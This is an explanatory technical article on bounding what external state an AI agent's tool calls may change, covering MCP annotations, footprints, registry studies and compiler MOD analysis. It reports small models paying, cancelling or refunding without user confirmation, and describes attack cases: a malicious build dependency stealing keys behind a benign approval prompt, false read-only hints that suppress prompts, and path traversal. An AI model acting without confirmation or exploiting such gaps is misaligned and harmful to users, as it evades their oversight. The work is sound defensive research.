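# Tracking which external state an AI agent's tool calls may modify

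## What it means for a tool call to be able to change something

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The model only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are programs that edit a file, query a database or send a message. Each tool call can change something in the world. Tracking which external state a call may modify means working out what it could change, either in advance or at the moment of the call. Compiler writers have long faced a similar question, because they need to know which variables a procedure might overwrite before they can safely reorder the code around it. In an agent, the procedures are tools from many suppliers, some running on machines the user cannot inspect, and a model decides as it works which tools to call and with what arguments.

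### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

The program around the model is the *harness*. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), it supplies the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's context (the text the model receives as input). To write a file, the model emits a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the harness carries it out. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the part between the model and the tool as a regular, deterministic program that contacts the tool, appends the answer to the model's input and runs the model again. A session may repeat this loop hundreds of times, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Because conventional software handles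 every request, someone can check at that point what a call could change, and refuse it.

Many tools come from outside the harness. A common way to connect them is the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Its main development kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server offers tools and can run on the user's machine or remotely (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). The harness sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its arguments. To use a tool, the harness sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, for instance `get_weather` with the location New York.

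A tool's definition can also carry *annotations*, machine-readable statements about its behaviour, such as a hint that the tool only reads. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) makes them optional and requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. No field in the definition lists the resources that a call changes, and the plain-language description can omit much of what the tool does. Adam and colleagues give the example of `write_file`, a tool described as writing content to a path. Its code also sends the size of the content to a metrics module.

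A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each sub-agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own context, instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary of its work. For the agent that starts it, running a sub-agent is another tool call. The changes a sub-agent can make depend on its tools. For example, Anthropic describes a documentation reviewer that cannot modify the files it reviews because it only has tools for reading and searching.

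### A release assistant

A software team might, for example, use an agent called a release assistant to publish notes on each new version of its product. The agent has four tools.

- `read_ticket(id)` fetches one entry from the team's issue tracker.
- `publish_notes(version)` collects the closed tickets for a version and writes them up in a file on the public site. If the site had no notes for that version before, the tool also asks a mail service to announce them to subscribers.
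- `run_command(text)` passes a line of text to the shell of the build machine, which executes it.
- `delegate(task)` starts a sub-agent with a task in plain words. The sub-agent holds a tool that the assistant itself lacks, `update_ticket(id, text)`, which rewrites a ticket.

All of these tools touch *external state*, meaning everything outside the model's context that persists or that others can see, such as files, database records, sent messages, and cloud resources. A message that its sender deletes after a minute still counts if somebody could have read it before then. *Cordon* (2026), a proposal for running agents' tool calls as transactions, applies the same criterion, treating a side effect as committed once it is durable or externally visible. A *resource* is one named piece of external state. The pattern `ticket:42` names a single ticket, and `ticket:*` stands for all tickets.

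| Call | What it might change |
|---|---|
| `read_ticket(42)` | Nothing, unless the tracker's own access log counts |
| `publish_notes("2.4")` | `file:notes/2.4`, and `message:subscribers` if no notes for 2.4 exist yet |
| `run_command("make docs")` | Whatever the command's operating-system account can write, including remote systems whose keys it can use |
| `delegate("tidy the 2.4 tickets")` | `ticket:*`, through the sub-agent's `update_ticket` |
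| `update_ticket(42, text)`, from the sub-agent | `ticket:42` |

Whether a tool call can change something depends on which resources a team has already decided to track. Most teams would leave out the access log, for example, but a team under a privacy audit might include it.

`run_command` is the hard case because a command's text doesn't show everything it may change. `make docs` looks harmless, but its effects depend on a build file and every program that file starts. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust project, in a project with a malicious dependency. The build script reads the user's private login key and alters the shell configuration, while the approval prompt displays an ordinary build command. Anthropic points out that a shell tool gives the harness only a string, which has the same form for every action, whereas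 a dedicated tool has typed arguments that the harness can check. Someone who read the build file and all the programs it starts could narrow the set of things `make docs` may change, but based on the text alone, that set must include everything the account can change.

`delegate` is difficult because a task described in plain words doesn't restrict what the sub-agent can do. If the assistant asks for the 2.4 tickets to be tidied, the sub-agent's tool still accepts any ticket number.

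### What could change, what must change, what did change

The *may-modify set* of a call contains every resource that the call could change in at least one possible execution. For a tool *t* with arguments *a* in a state *s*:

*M(t, a, s)* = { *r* : some execution of *t* with arguments *a*, starting from *s*, changes resource *r* }

The definition should cover both a call's arguments and the state it acts on. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of actions that attackers induce in agents, includes office tools that illustrate each. An e-mail tool takes the recipient as an argument, so the arguments are enough to tell whether a message leaves the organisation. Rescheduling a meeting may also affect outsiders, but one has to look up the meeting's attendees to find out.

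"Some execution" includes any that could result from chance, timing or a remote service's response. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) represents these possibilities by modelling a tool as a relation *D(i, s, s′)*, which holds when state *s′* can occur during a call with input *i* that starts from state *s*. A may-modify set can be derived from this relation by collecting every resource whose value in some admitted *s′* differs from its value in *s*. Because *s′* can be an intermediate or final state, the set includes a file that a command creates and then deletes.

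The relation must also admit changes that happen while the call runs, such as a price moving or mail arriving, but the may-modify set leaves these out because the call did not cause them. The set does include the effects of activity the call starts elsewhere, such as the work of a sub-agent or an action scheduled for later. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) counts these among the effects that a tool's interface does not show. The set excludes what other people freely choose to do in response. For example, if a supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) classes the supplier's action as an external party's effect, which the agent cannot undo. Where to stop following consequences is partly a convention, but anyone comparing two bounds has to know that both stop at the same point.

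Whoever computes the set usually doesn't know all of *a* and *s*, and must then take the union over every possibility still open. For example, before the model has filled in the version, `publish_notes` could write any file matching `file:notes/*`. A *footprint* records this compactly by describing the resources a tool reads and writes as patterns over its arguments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives the tool `update_event` the footprint `event:{event_id}` in a simulated office built to train small models, and an argument that is still unknown becomes a wildcard. Ciliberto and colleagues treat hidden state with the same caution by requiring a call to be acceptable in every permitted state compatible with what the agent can see.

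The resources a tool call *could* change can differ from those it *must* change and those it *did* change in a particular run. Suppose that no notes for 2.4 exist and the assistant calls `publish_notes("2.4")`. The call could change both the file and the announcement. It must change only the file, because the mail service may refuse the request, and if the disk can be full, it need not change even the file. For any completed run, the resources that must change are among those that did, and those that did are among those that could. So no number of runs can settle what could change. After a hundred runs with the mail service down, `message:subscribers` is absent from every record but still belongs to the set of resources that could change.

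Even after a tool call, the harness may not know for a while what changed. Trofimov and Novikov separate the history of events in the world from the history of what the harness observed. If a payment call times out, the payment has either gone through or not, but the harness's only observation is "unknown".

### Sound and precise estimates

No method can compute the exact set for every program. In *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach recall the results of Turing and Rice, which show that all interesting properties of program behaviour are undecidable. For example, a script run by `run_command` could run an arbitrary program and overwrite the release notes once that program finishes. Whether the script can change the notes then depends on whether the program ever finishes, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. Every general method therefore works with an estimate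 *E* instead of the true set *M*.

An estimate is *sound*, or an *over-approximation*, if it includes every resource that could change, so that every member of *M* is also in *E*. It is *precise* if it includes few resources that could not change. The terms come from program analysis, and *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in that field, uses them in the same sense. As Lund University's *May Analysis* notes, they reverse when the question is which resources must change. A sound answer then names only resources that every execution changes, and may leave some out.

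The two easiest estimates of what a tool call may change are "nothing" and "everything." The first is as precise as an estimate can be, but it is unsound for any tool that writes. The second is sound for all tools, but a harness that relied on it would have to interrupt the user for `read_ticket` as readily as for `run_command`. Zhong and colleagues observe that frequent prompts lead people to approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off, so a sound estimate with no precision can leave users unprotected. The manifesto reports a similar experience with ordinary code. Analysis tools could assume that a difficult language feature may do anything, but their builders choose not to because the results would be too imprecise to use.

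The useful estimates lie between these. For `delegate`, the bound `ticket:*` is sound but rather loose. Narrowing it to the tickets for 2.4 would make it tighter but unsound, since nothing prevents the sub-agent from rewriting other tickets.

### What the set is for

The most direct use for the set of external state a call may modify is in approving calls. MCP's specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. The command `make docs` alone doesn't give a person enough to judge the call, so it helps to show that it could alter the public notes and write to every subscriber. The harness can also use the set to decide when to ask for approval, letting a call through if its set includes nothing sensitive.

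A harness can save time by running tool calls in parallel if they will not interfere with each other. The usual test is that neither call could write what the other reads or writes. Kovalenko and Redchych take this test from type-and-effect systems, a compiler technique from the 1980s. `read_ticket(42)` and `publish_notes("2.4")` pass, but `read_ticket(42)` and `delegate` fail because the sub-agent might be rewriting ticket 42. The test can miss conflicts if the list of resources it relies on is incomplete. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. Because they concern different reservations, the test would detect the conflict only if the budget were also listed as a resource.

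On the same trip, the agent undoes the hotel booking by cancelling it, but it can't recover the cost of the non-refundable flight. A sound may-modify set identifies everything worth copying before a call, and those copies are enough to restore a file. They can't reverse a purchase or a sent message, so the harness needs information on whether a remedy exists for each of those resources.

Retrying a call also requires extra information. If a payment succeeds but the acknowledgement is lost, a harness that retries the call pays twice. A call whose set is empty is safe to repeat. Whether any other call is safe to repeat depends on whether it is *idempotent*, meaning that running it twice leaves the same state as running it once. `update_ticket(42, text)` is idempotent if it only replaces the ticket's text, but sending an e-mail is not.

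An auditor works backwards from what changed. A change outside the set of state that a call may modify means that the bound was wrong or that something other than the call was responsible. Records of calls can also reveal breaches of policy. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed such records against the tools' declared effects and counted 94 deletions and sends that a small model had made in their simulated office without the user's confirmation. Some experimental evidence indicates that this information also helps agents directly. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) varied the tool interface while holding the task, the failures and the model fixed, and found that explicit descriptions of effects reduced duplicate and unsafe external actions.

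There are five main ways to find the set of external state that a call may change. Tool authors can declare it in annotations or footprints that accompany the tool's definition. An analysis program can read the tool's code and collect every write the code could reach. Developers can write the agent in a language that records effects, so that the compiler tracks them through the whole program. An administrator can use permissions as an upper bound, since a call cannot change anything its account and credentials don't let it change. Or the system can run the call but hold its changes in a separate layer, and observe them before anyone makes them permanent. This is known as *staging*.

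## Having tools declare what they change

A tool's author is often the only person who knows everything it changes. For example, `publish_notes` may write to every subscriber, but its name and arguments don't show this. The author could record the fact in one line of the tool's definition, where every agent that uses the tool would find it. Among other approaches, analysing a tool requires its code, and staging its changes requires control of the system where they happen. A user has neither when the tool runs on a supplier's server, which is common. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in MCP's official registry in August 2026, and almost half were available only as remote services.

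Declarations also don't take much work. For each tool in their simulated office, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote little more than one category, one yes-or-no flag and a footprint. They point out that this is less work than labelling records of agents' behaviour by hand.

Still, a declaration is only the supplier's claim about what a tool changes. MCP's annotations contain little detail, and many tools lack them. It is harder to establish how often the annotations are false.

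### The four hints in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced tool annotations in its March 2025 revision. They consist of a display title and four true-or-false hints. The table below gives the hints' defaults and uses that MCP's maintainers suggested in a March 2026 post, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*. The client is the part of the harness that communicates with the server.

| Hint | Question it answers | Answer if omitted | Possible use by a client |
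|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unmodified? | No | Skip the confirmation prompt if it does |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes | Warn the user before running it |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure if it is |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it interact with outside entities? | Yes | Check its output for untrusted content |

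Under the defaults, a client treats a tool without annotations as one that may change anything, which is sound but completely imprecise. Marking a tool as read-only amounts to estimating that it changes nothing. The hints offer little in between. `publish_notes` would count as destructive because it can overwrite existing notes, and as open-world because it can send mail. Someone asked to approve the call would learn that it might destroy something and might reach outsiders, but not that it could overwrite the public notes for 2.4 and email the subscriber list. If the tool only created new files, its author could fairly set `destructiveHint` to false, even though an announcement can't be recalled once subscribers have read it.

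A server can also give a false hint, such as marking a tool as read-only when it deletes the user's files. While reviewing the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification's rule on untrusted servers was a compromise, since it lets each client decide which servers to trust. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for Java developers, is closer to Hosmer's position. It advises clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

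According to the maintainers, most clients in practice treat installing a server as trusting it, so an incorrect hint from an installed server can still switch off a prompt. Setting `readOnlyHint` to true for a harmful tool removes a prompt the user needed. This is a much more serious error than leaving it at false for a harmless tool, which only causes an unnecessary prompt.

The March post listed five open proposals for additions, such as `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint`, and announced an interest group to consider them together. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, first issued on 20 April 2026, names facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI. The group can recommend changes but not make them. Its initial agenda contained four draft proposals. None of them appears in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July 2026 revision, so the current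 specification still has only the original hints.

Much of this work concerns leaks rather than modifications. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent is open to data theft because it can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate externally. The draft on trust and sensitivity addresses this danger. As its author summarizes it in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, the draft would mark sensitive and private data, and the marks would persist as the data moves from call to call. They could help a client notice that private data is about to leave, but they wouldn't identify which records a call may change. SEP-1862 itself, called Tool Resolution, is more relevant to that problem because it concerns checks made before a call runs. The interest group has also left open whether annotations should be able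 to vary from one call to the next.

### What a footprint adds

A hint is the same for every call to a tool, while a footprint depends on the call's arguments. In EffectWorld, the set of simulated tools that Kovalenko and Redchych built, the footprint of `update_event` covers only the event being updated, while `find_events` reads every event (`event:*`). A harness can therefore run updates to events 7 and 9 in parallel, but it can't run a search alongside either. MCP's hints would be the same for both updates, so they would not show which event each one changes.

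Wildcards for unknown arguments matter in EffectWorld because the model can issue several calls in one turn and use an earlier call's result as the event number for a later one. Until that result arrives, the harness must assume that the later call could write to any event, or `event:*`. Once the number is known, the bound shrinks to that one event.

For the release assistant, the footprints might look like this:

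| Tool | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket(id)` | `ticket:{id}` | Nothing |
| `update_ticket(id, text)` | Nothing | `ticket:{id}` |
| `publish_notes(version)` | `ticket:*`, `file:notes/{version}` | `file:notes/{version}`, `message:subscribers` |
| `run_command(text)` | Anything the account can read | Anything the account can write |

The entry for `publish_notes` must always include the announcement, because a pattern over the arguments can't depend on which notes already exist. The footprint therefore covers everything a call might change, but it sometimes includes the announcement when the call won't affect it. For `run_command`, the footprint adds nothing to what the account's permissions already show.

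EffectWorld also sorts tools by the kind of effect they have. A *pure* tool only computes, a *read* tool reads state, a *write* tool makes a change that can be corrected later, and a *destructive* tool does something irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych separate *write* from *destructive* by the consequences of the action. They count sending an email as destructive because its recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. In MCP, the alternative to a destructive change is an additive one, so a tool's author could reasonably classify the same tool as additive.

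A harness can use such declarations to stop calls as well as to schedule them. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that, just before each call runs, expands it into an operation, a target resource and a degree of persistence, and compares these with what the user's request authorises. Its guarantees cover only effects that the declarations represent.

### Checking an agent's conduct against declarations

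Kovalenko and Redchych's verifier replays an agent's recorded calls from a fresh starting state and checks three rules:

- Every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed.
- The agent must not repeat a write that is not idempotent.
- The agent must read a resource before writing to it.

If the release assistant's sub-agent rewrote ticket 42 after reading only ticket 41, the footprints would show the breach. The verifier doesn't need human labels or a second model as a judge.

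An optimiser can use the same declarations to remove redundant calls. For example, a second read of an event is redundant if no call in between could have written to that event. Kovalenko and Redchych tested this on deliberately wasteful plans that averaged 4.52 calls per task, when 2.11 would have been enough. Their optimiser cut every plan to the minimum number of calls. It accepted a shorter plan only if a replay ended in the same state. This checks the recorded case but doesn't prove that the plans are equivalent from every starting state.

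All of these checks assume the declarations are true. That is reasonable in EffectWorld because the researchers built the tools and the declarations together. Elsewhere, a tool that deletes records but is labeled "read" would pass the confirmation rule every time.

Kovalenko and Redchych also trained small models on sessions from the simulated office, then tested them on an online shop whose tools were new to the models. After training, the main model, Qwen3-4B, completed 83% of the shopping tasks, up from 74%. But the number of times it paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation also rose, from 7 to 24 over 547 tasks. Three other small models each made one or two such calls before training and between 6 and 45 afterwards.

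One possible explanation is that the models were never shown the declarations. They received only each tool's name, description and arguments, and may have learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names. The researchers trained another version with the effects written into the tool descriptions and some of the office tools renamed. It made 19 unconfirmed calls, a drop that was not statistically significant and still left it well above the untrained model's 7. None of these models had more than four billion parameters, and stronger ones may make better use of declared effects. *Callability Is Not Operability*, for example, found fewer unsafe actions when the interface spelled out effects.

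The verifier identified all 24 calls from the declarations. A harness with the same declarations could have held each call until the user confirmed it, without relying on the model to act on the hint.

### How many tools carry hints

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of MCP's registry on 27 July 2026 and asked each of the 9,234 servers with a remote address for its list of tools, without calling any of the tools. Of these servers, 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. Of those tools, 74.0% had at least one of the four hints.

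One publisher raised that figure considerably by supplying 45% of the tools and setting all four hints on every one. Among the remaining tools, 52.8% had at least one hint.

More than half of all the tools were marked read-only and also had a `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning for read-only tools. Only 12.9% had a classification as destructive or additive that applied, and only 3.1% were marked as destructive. Leaving out the dominant publisher barely changes these two figures. They are low partly because so many tools are marked read-only, and a client needs no further classification for those. But the census recorded only what servers declare, so it can't show how many of the other tools are destructive.

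Afsar randomly sampled 400 of 7,258 servers that people install from npm (a public repository of JavaScript packages) and run on their own machines. He tried to start each one once, without supplying passwords or repairing anything, and only 195 worked. Those 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations.

In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 26.0% of tools have no annotations. One dominant publisher accounts for about two thirds of the gap between this figure and Afsar's, since the share rises to 47.2% without that publisher's tools. The rest is probably because the census covered hosted services, while Afsar's sample covered local packages and excluded any that needed credentials or failed to start. Neither study establishes why hosted services would annotate more of their tools.

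The percentages also depend on a few large servers. Every server in Afsar's sample annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122 servers). Since one server had 300 tools, a single developer's choice could shift the total by several points. Choosing well-known servers also makes annotation coverage look better. When Afsar applied the same method to a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, the share of tools without annotations was 41.5%.

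Even the MCP project was slow to add the hints to its own examples. Before a change merged in May 2026, only one of the 18 tools on its "Everything" example server had annotations (olaservo, 2026, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*).

If a client applies the defaults, a missing hint makes tracking less precise but still sound. The maintainers report, however, that clients vary in how strictly they apply them. If a client treats a missing hint as permission, any tool without one may change state unannounced.

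### Whether descriptions match the code

The evidence on accuracy is better for tools' plain-language descriptions than for their hints. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, comparing what each tool's name, arguments and description convey with what its code does. They judged 1,907 of the tools (9.93%) inconsistent.

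To count as consistent, a tool has to meet two conditions. The function that its description claims must match the one that its code performs, and its effects must satisfy

Ψ_act ⊆ Ψ_claim

where Ψ_act is the set of effects that the code actually has and Ψ_claim is the set that the description discloses. This is the same as requiring an estimate to be sound. The condition places no limit on how many effects a description claims, so it doesn't test precision.

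Shi and colleagues divide the failures into seven types. Four concern the tool's function: the description may omit something the tool does, include something it cannot do, describe a different task, or be too vague to show what the tool does. The other three are undeclared side effects: heavy use of computing resources, changes to persistent state, and sending data to outside parties. One tool, described as saving generated code to a file, also changed the file's permissions. Another, which was supposed to convert PDFs locally, uploaded them to an external service. A third, described as running queries "safely" on a salaries database, accepted any database command and committed the result.

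Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of the inconsistent cases, or roughly 470 tools. This figure is only a loose guide to how many tools make hidden changes. It includes tools that merely use a lot of computing power, and it leaves out tools whose hidden changes were a lesser fault, because the researchers counted each tool under its main fault.

The 19,200 programs were too many to read by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare each tool's code with its description. Their software collected the code for the model, taking each tool's main function and the project's own helper functions up to three calls deep. In a test on 400 tools that people had also checked, the model missed more than half of the inconsistent ones when asked whether description and code were consistent. When asked whether they were *inconsistent*, it caught all of them, but about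 a fifth of the tools it flagged were fine. The researchers therefore asked both questions and used a third prompt to settle disagreements. With this method, 96% of the tools flagged in the test were inconsistent, and the model caught 97% of the inconsistent tools.

The second of these figures is probably too favourable. The test used 200 tools that the system had flagged and 200 that it had passed, but in the full collection passed tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one. Reviewers found that 5 of the 200 passed tools were inconsistent. At that rate, the judge would have missed about 380 inconsistent tools in the full collection and caught about 83% of all inconsistent ones. The 9.93% rate is also calculated from a total that includes 2,170 tools with no description to check. Without them, the measured rate is 11.2%, and correcting for the judge's errors raises it to about 13%.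 This correction is rough because it is based on only a handful of errors.

These results show that developers often misdescribe their own tools, but not how often a `readOnlyHint` is false, because the study didn't compare hints with code. Malice is not the only reason, as Shi and colleagues point to descriptions that developers failed to update as the code changed. Descriptions of closed remote services can go out of date in the same way, and users depend on these most because they have no code to check.

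### Hints and contracts

MCP's maintainers accept that their annotations guarantee nothing. In the March post, they distinguish hints, which inform decisions, from contracts, which enforce them. They argue that a proposed annotation that is valuable only when true belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. For example, they recommend network controls or a sandbox to guarantee that a tool can't send data out. They want hints to remain useful even when some servers get them wrong, for instance as one of several signals in a system that enforces a company's policies.

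This is a fair defence of the four hints, but not of using them as a bound on what a call may change. Such a bound is useful only if it is true, so by the maintainers' own test it would have to be a contract. Their most common use for annotations, skipping the prompt for a read-only tool, already relies on a hint almost as if it were a contract. It makes sense only if the tool really is read-only, which is why they limit this use to trusted servers.

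Trust is less of an obstacle for a team that writes both the tools and the harness. MCP lets servers attach their own data to a tool in its `_meta` field, so the release team could publish footprints there today, though clients made by other people would not be built to read them.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose making declarations compulsory. Each MCP server would have to label a tool's capabilities (such as read-only or read-write), the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output. A program outside the agent would check each call against rules based on these labels. They tested the idea on a formal model of a calendar agent. An automated search soon found ways for private details to end up in an email without the rules, but found none with them in the sequences of steps it explored.

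That result assumes the labels are correct. Making labels compulsory would address missing labels but not false ones. For tools from an open market, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification, and they hope some labels can eventually be verified against the code. Synopses computed from the code would remove the need to trust the tool's author, at least where the code is available.

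Even a true hint may leave out information a harness needs. `idempotentHint` can indicate that repeating a call is safe, but it doesn't supply a key the service could use to recognise the repeat. Trofimov and Novikov found that the hints could not fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight kinds of failure in their catalogue. They recommend that any fuller system of declarations distinguish between established, assumed and unknown properties. In the release assistant, the team could read the code for `publish_notes` to establish that it writes only one file. Until the mail service offered some way to check, they could only assume that it sends each announcement only once.

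## How program analysis bounds what code may change

A team that has the code for `publish_notes` can read it and list every write. This is tedious, because a write may be several function calls deep, and someone has to repeat the work after each update. Compiler writers began automating the job in the 1970s. The technique is called *side-effect analysis*, or *MOD analysis*, after the usual name for the set of things a function may modify.

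Compilers use program analysis to decide which steps they can safely skip or reorder. *An Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis Algorithm* (Barth, 1977) gives a three-line example. The first line computes `y/z`, the second calls another function, and the third computes `y/z` again. The compiler can reuse the earlier result only if the call leaves `y` and `z` unchanged. Optimisers traditionally assumed that a call might change anything, so they carried no information past it.

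The MOD set helps the compiler by showing which variables can't change. Cooper, Kennedy and Torczon (1986), in *Interprocedural Optimization*, point out that this is true only of variables outside the set, since those in it may or may not change. They use this to work out which parts of a program need recompiling after an edit. Code compiled earlier is still correct if a variable drops out of a MOD set, because the compiler had already allowed for the variable staying the same, so only an addition can break it. A release team could apply the same rule to its approval settings when a tool's code changes. An old setting would still be safe after an update that removes the announcement, but could become unsafe if the update adds a second mailing list.

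### The equation

A function can modify something by writing to it or by calling another function that does. If *f* contains *n* calls, to functions *g*₁ to *gₙ*, then

MOD(*f*) = DIRECT(*f*) ∪ bind₁(MOD(*g*₁)) ∪ … ∪ bindₙ(MOD(*gₙ*))

DIRECT(*f*) contains what *f* itself writes. Each *bind* translates a called function's set into the caller's terms by replacing parameters with the arguments the caller passes. If `render(version)` writes `file:notes/{version}.md`, a function that calls `render("2.4")` may modify `file:notes/2.4.md`. Translation also drops the called function's local variables, which no longer exist when the call ends. *Interprocedural Analysis*, a set of course notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives the equation for the variables a function reads and a similar method for those it modifies.

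The equation ignores the order of statements and the conditions that guard them. In their *Retrospective* on this work, Cooper and Kennedy (2003) credit Banning with distinguishing such *flow-insensitive* problems from *flow-sensitive* ones, whose answers depend on the path execution takes. Myers (1980) explains in *A Precise and Efficient Algorithm for Determining Existential Summary Data Flow Information* that ignoring the path works here because a write that may happen somewhere in a function's body may happen when the function runs. Working out what *must* happen is much harder, because the analysis then has to check every path.

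### Working it through for `publish_notes`

Suppose the code behind `publish_notes` looks like this. The helper functions defined elsewhere only read or wait, except for the three whose names begin with `write`, `append` and `send`.

```
publish_notes(version):
    text = collect_tickets(version)
    is_new = not file_exists("notes/" + version + ".md")
    render(version, text)
    if is_new: notify("subscribers", text)
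    log("published " + version)

render(version, text):
    write_file("notes/" + version + ".md", text)

notify(channel, text):
    accepted = send_message(channel, text)
    if not accepted: retry(channel, text)

retry(channel, text):
    log("refused: " + channel)
    wait()
    if too_many_failures(): notify("release-team", text)
    else: notify(channel, text)

log(line):
    append_file("logs/publish", line)
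```

`notify` and `retry` call each other, so the analyser cannot compute either one's set first. Without `retry`, it would need only one pass to compute the sets for `render`, `notify` and `log` and then combine them for `publish_notes`.

To solve this problem, the analysis starts with the direct writes and repeatedly applies the equation to every function, each time using the sets from the previous round.

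| Function | Direct writes | Added in round 1 | Added in round 2 | Added in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `log` | `file:logs/publish` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| `render` | `file:notes/{version}.md` | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| `notify` | `message:{channel}` | Nothing | `file:logs/publish`, `message:release-team` | Nothing |
| `retry` | Nothing | `file:logs/publish`, `message:{channel}`, `message:release-team` | Nothing | Nothing |
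| `publish_notes` | Nothing | `file:notes/{version}.md`, `message:subscribers`, `file:logs/publish` | Nothing | `message:release-team` |

A fourth round adds nothing, so the sets now satisfy all five equations. They are a *fixed point*, because applying the equations again does not change them. The analyser has to continue until a round changes no function's set. If it had stopped in round 2 because the set for `publish_notes` did not change, it would have missed the message to the release team.

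For `publish_notes("2.4")`, the result contains `file:notes/2.4.md`, `message:subscribers`, `message:release-team` and `file:logs/publish`. Someone who wrote the tool's footprint from its main function alone would probably have listed only the first two. If the team doesn't care about the log, it can now leave it out deliberately.

The equations have other solutions. If we add `file:payroll` to the sets for `notify`, `retry` and `publish_notes`, every equation still holds, even though no line of code writes to that file. The equations allow this because `notify` may change the payroll file if `retry` may, and vice versa. The smallest solution, called the *least fixed point*, is the most precise. We find it by starting from the direct writes and adding only what the equations require.

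### Why the iteration stops

The sets only grow. This example has five functions and five patterns, so the table can hold at most 25 entries. Every round except the last adds at least one entry, so the process must end. The same argument applies to any program with finitely many functions and resource patterns.

File names can break that condition. For example, a backup function, `archive(path)`, might move a file to the same name with `.old` added. If that name is taken, the function first calls `archive(path + ".old")` to make room. The analysis then adds `{path}.old` to the function's MOD set in one round, `{path}.old.old` in the next, and so on without end. Saarland University's lecture slides on program analysis illustrate the problem with a counter. The iteration reaches a fixed point when a loop stops counting at 100, but may never reach one when the loop counts forever.

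The usual remedy is to force the set of patterns to be finite. An analyser could allow one `.old` and replace anything longer with `{path}*`. This pattern is sound because it covers every file in the chain, but it also covers unrelated files whose names start the same way.

According to Cooper and Kennedy, most compiler developers were reluctant to use Barth's method because it took time proportional to the cube of the number of functions plus the cube of the number of variables. In 1984, Cooper and Kennedy reached a nearly linear method by treating global variables and parameters separately. They later recast both parts as graph reachability problems. A function may modify a global variable if some chain of calls leads from it to a function that writes the variable. For parameters, the graph links each parameter to those it is passed to. For example, `retry` passes its `channel` to `notify`,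 which sends a message there, so `retry` may send a message to whatever its own `channel` names.

For a program with *N* functions, *E* calls and *V* variables, solving the equations takes time at most proportional to (*N* + *E*)*V*. No method could do much better, because writing out the answer alone can take that long. Compilers from Convex, Cray and Digital later used this kind of analysis. An agent's tool is usually far smaller than the programs those compilers handled, so the time to solve the equations is unlikely to be a practical limit.

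### Unknown arguments and file paths

The table gives the set for `publish_notes` in terms of `version`. If the version is still unknown, a wildcard replaces it, as in a footprint, which gives `file:notes/*.md`.

Arguments inside the code can be unknown too. The analysis can name the list because the call to `notify` contains the literal text "subscribers". If the code read the channel from a settings file, the bound would be `message:*`, which includes every mailing list the service can reach. Compilers recover some of this precision by tracking which parameters always receive the same constant. Cooper and colleagues note that finding all such constants is undecidable, so their system computes an approximation.

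With file paths, even a wildcard pattern can fail to cover every file the code may change. Suppose the pattern is `file:notes/*.md` and the model supplies `../index` as the version. The code then writes to `notes/../index.md`, which begins with `notes/` as the pattern requires. But the operating system interprets `..` as the folder above, so the code writes to the site's home page, `index.md`, which is outside `notes/`.

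A prefix is therefore a safe bound only after *normalisation*, which means working out the full path that the operating system will use. The code has to resolve every `..` and every symbolic link (a file that points to another file), and only then compare the result with the full path of the `notes` folder. The comparison must include the slash after `notes`, or a folder called `notes-private` would also pass. If another program can replace a file with a link between the check and the write, the write may change a file that the code never checked.

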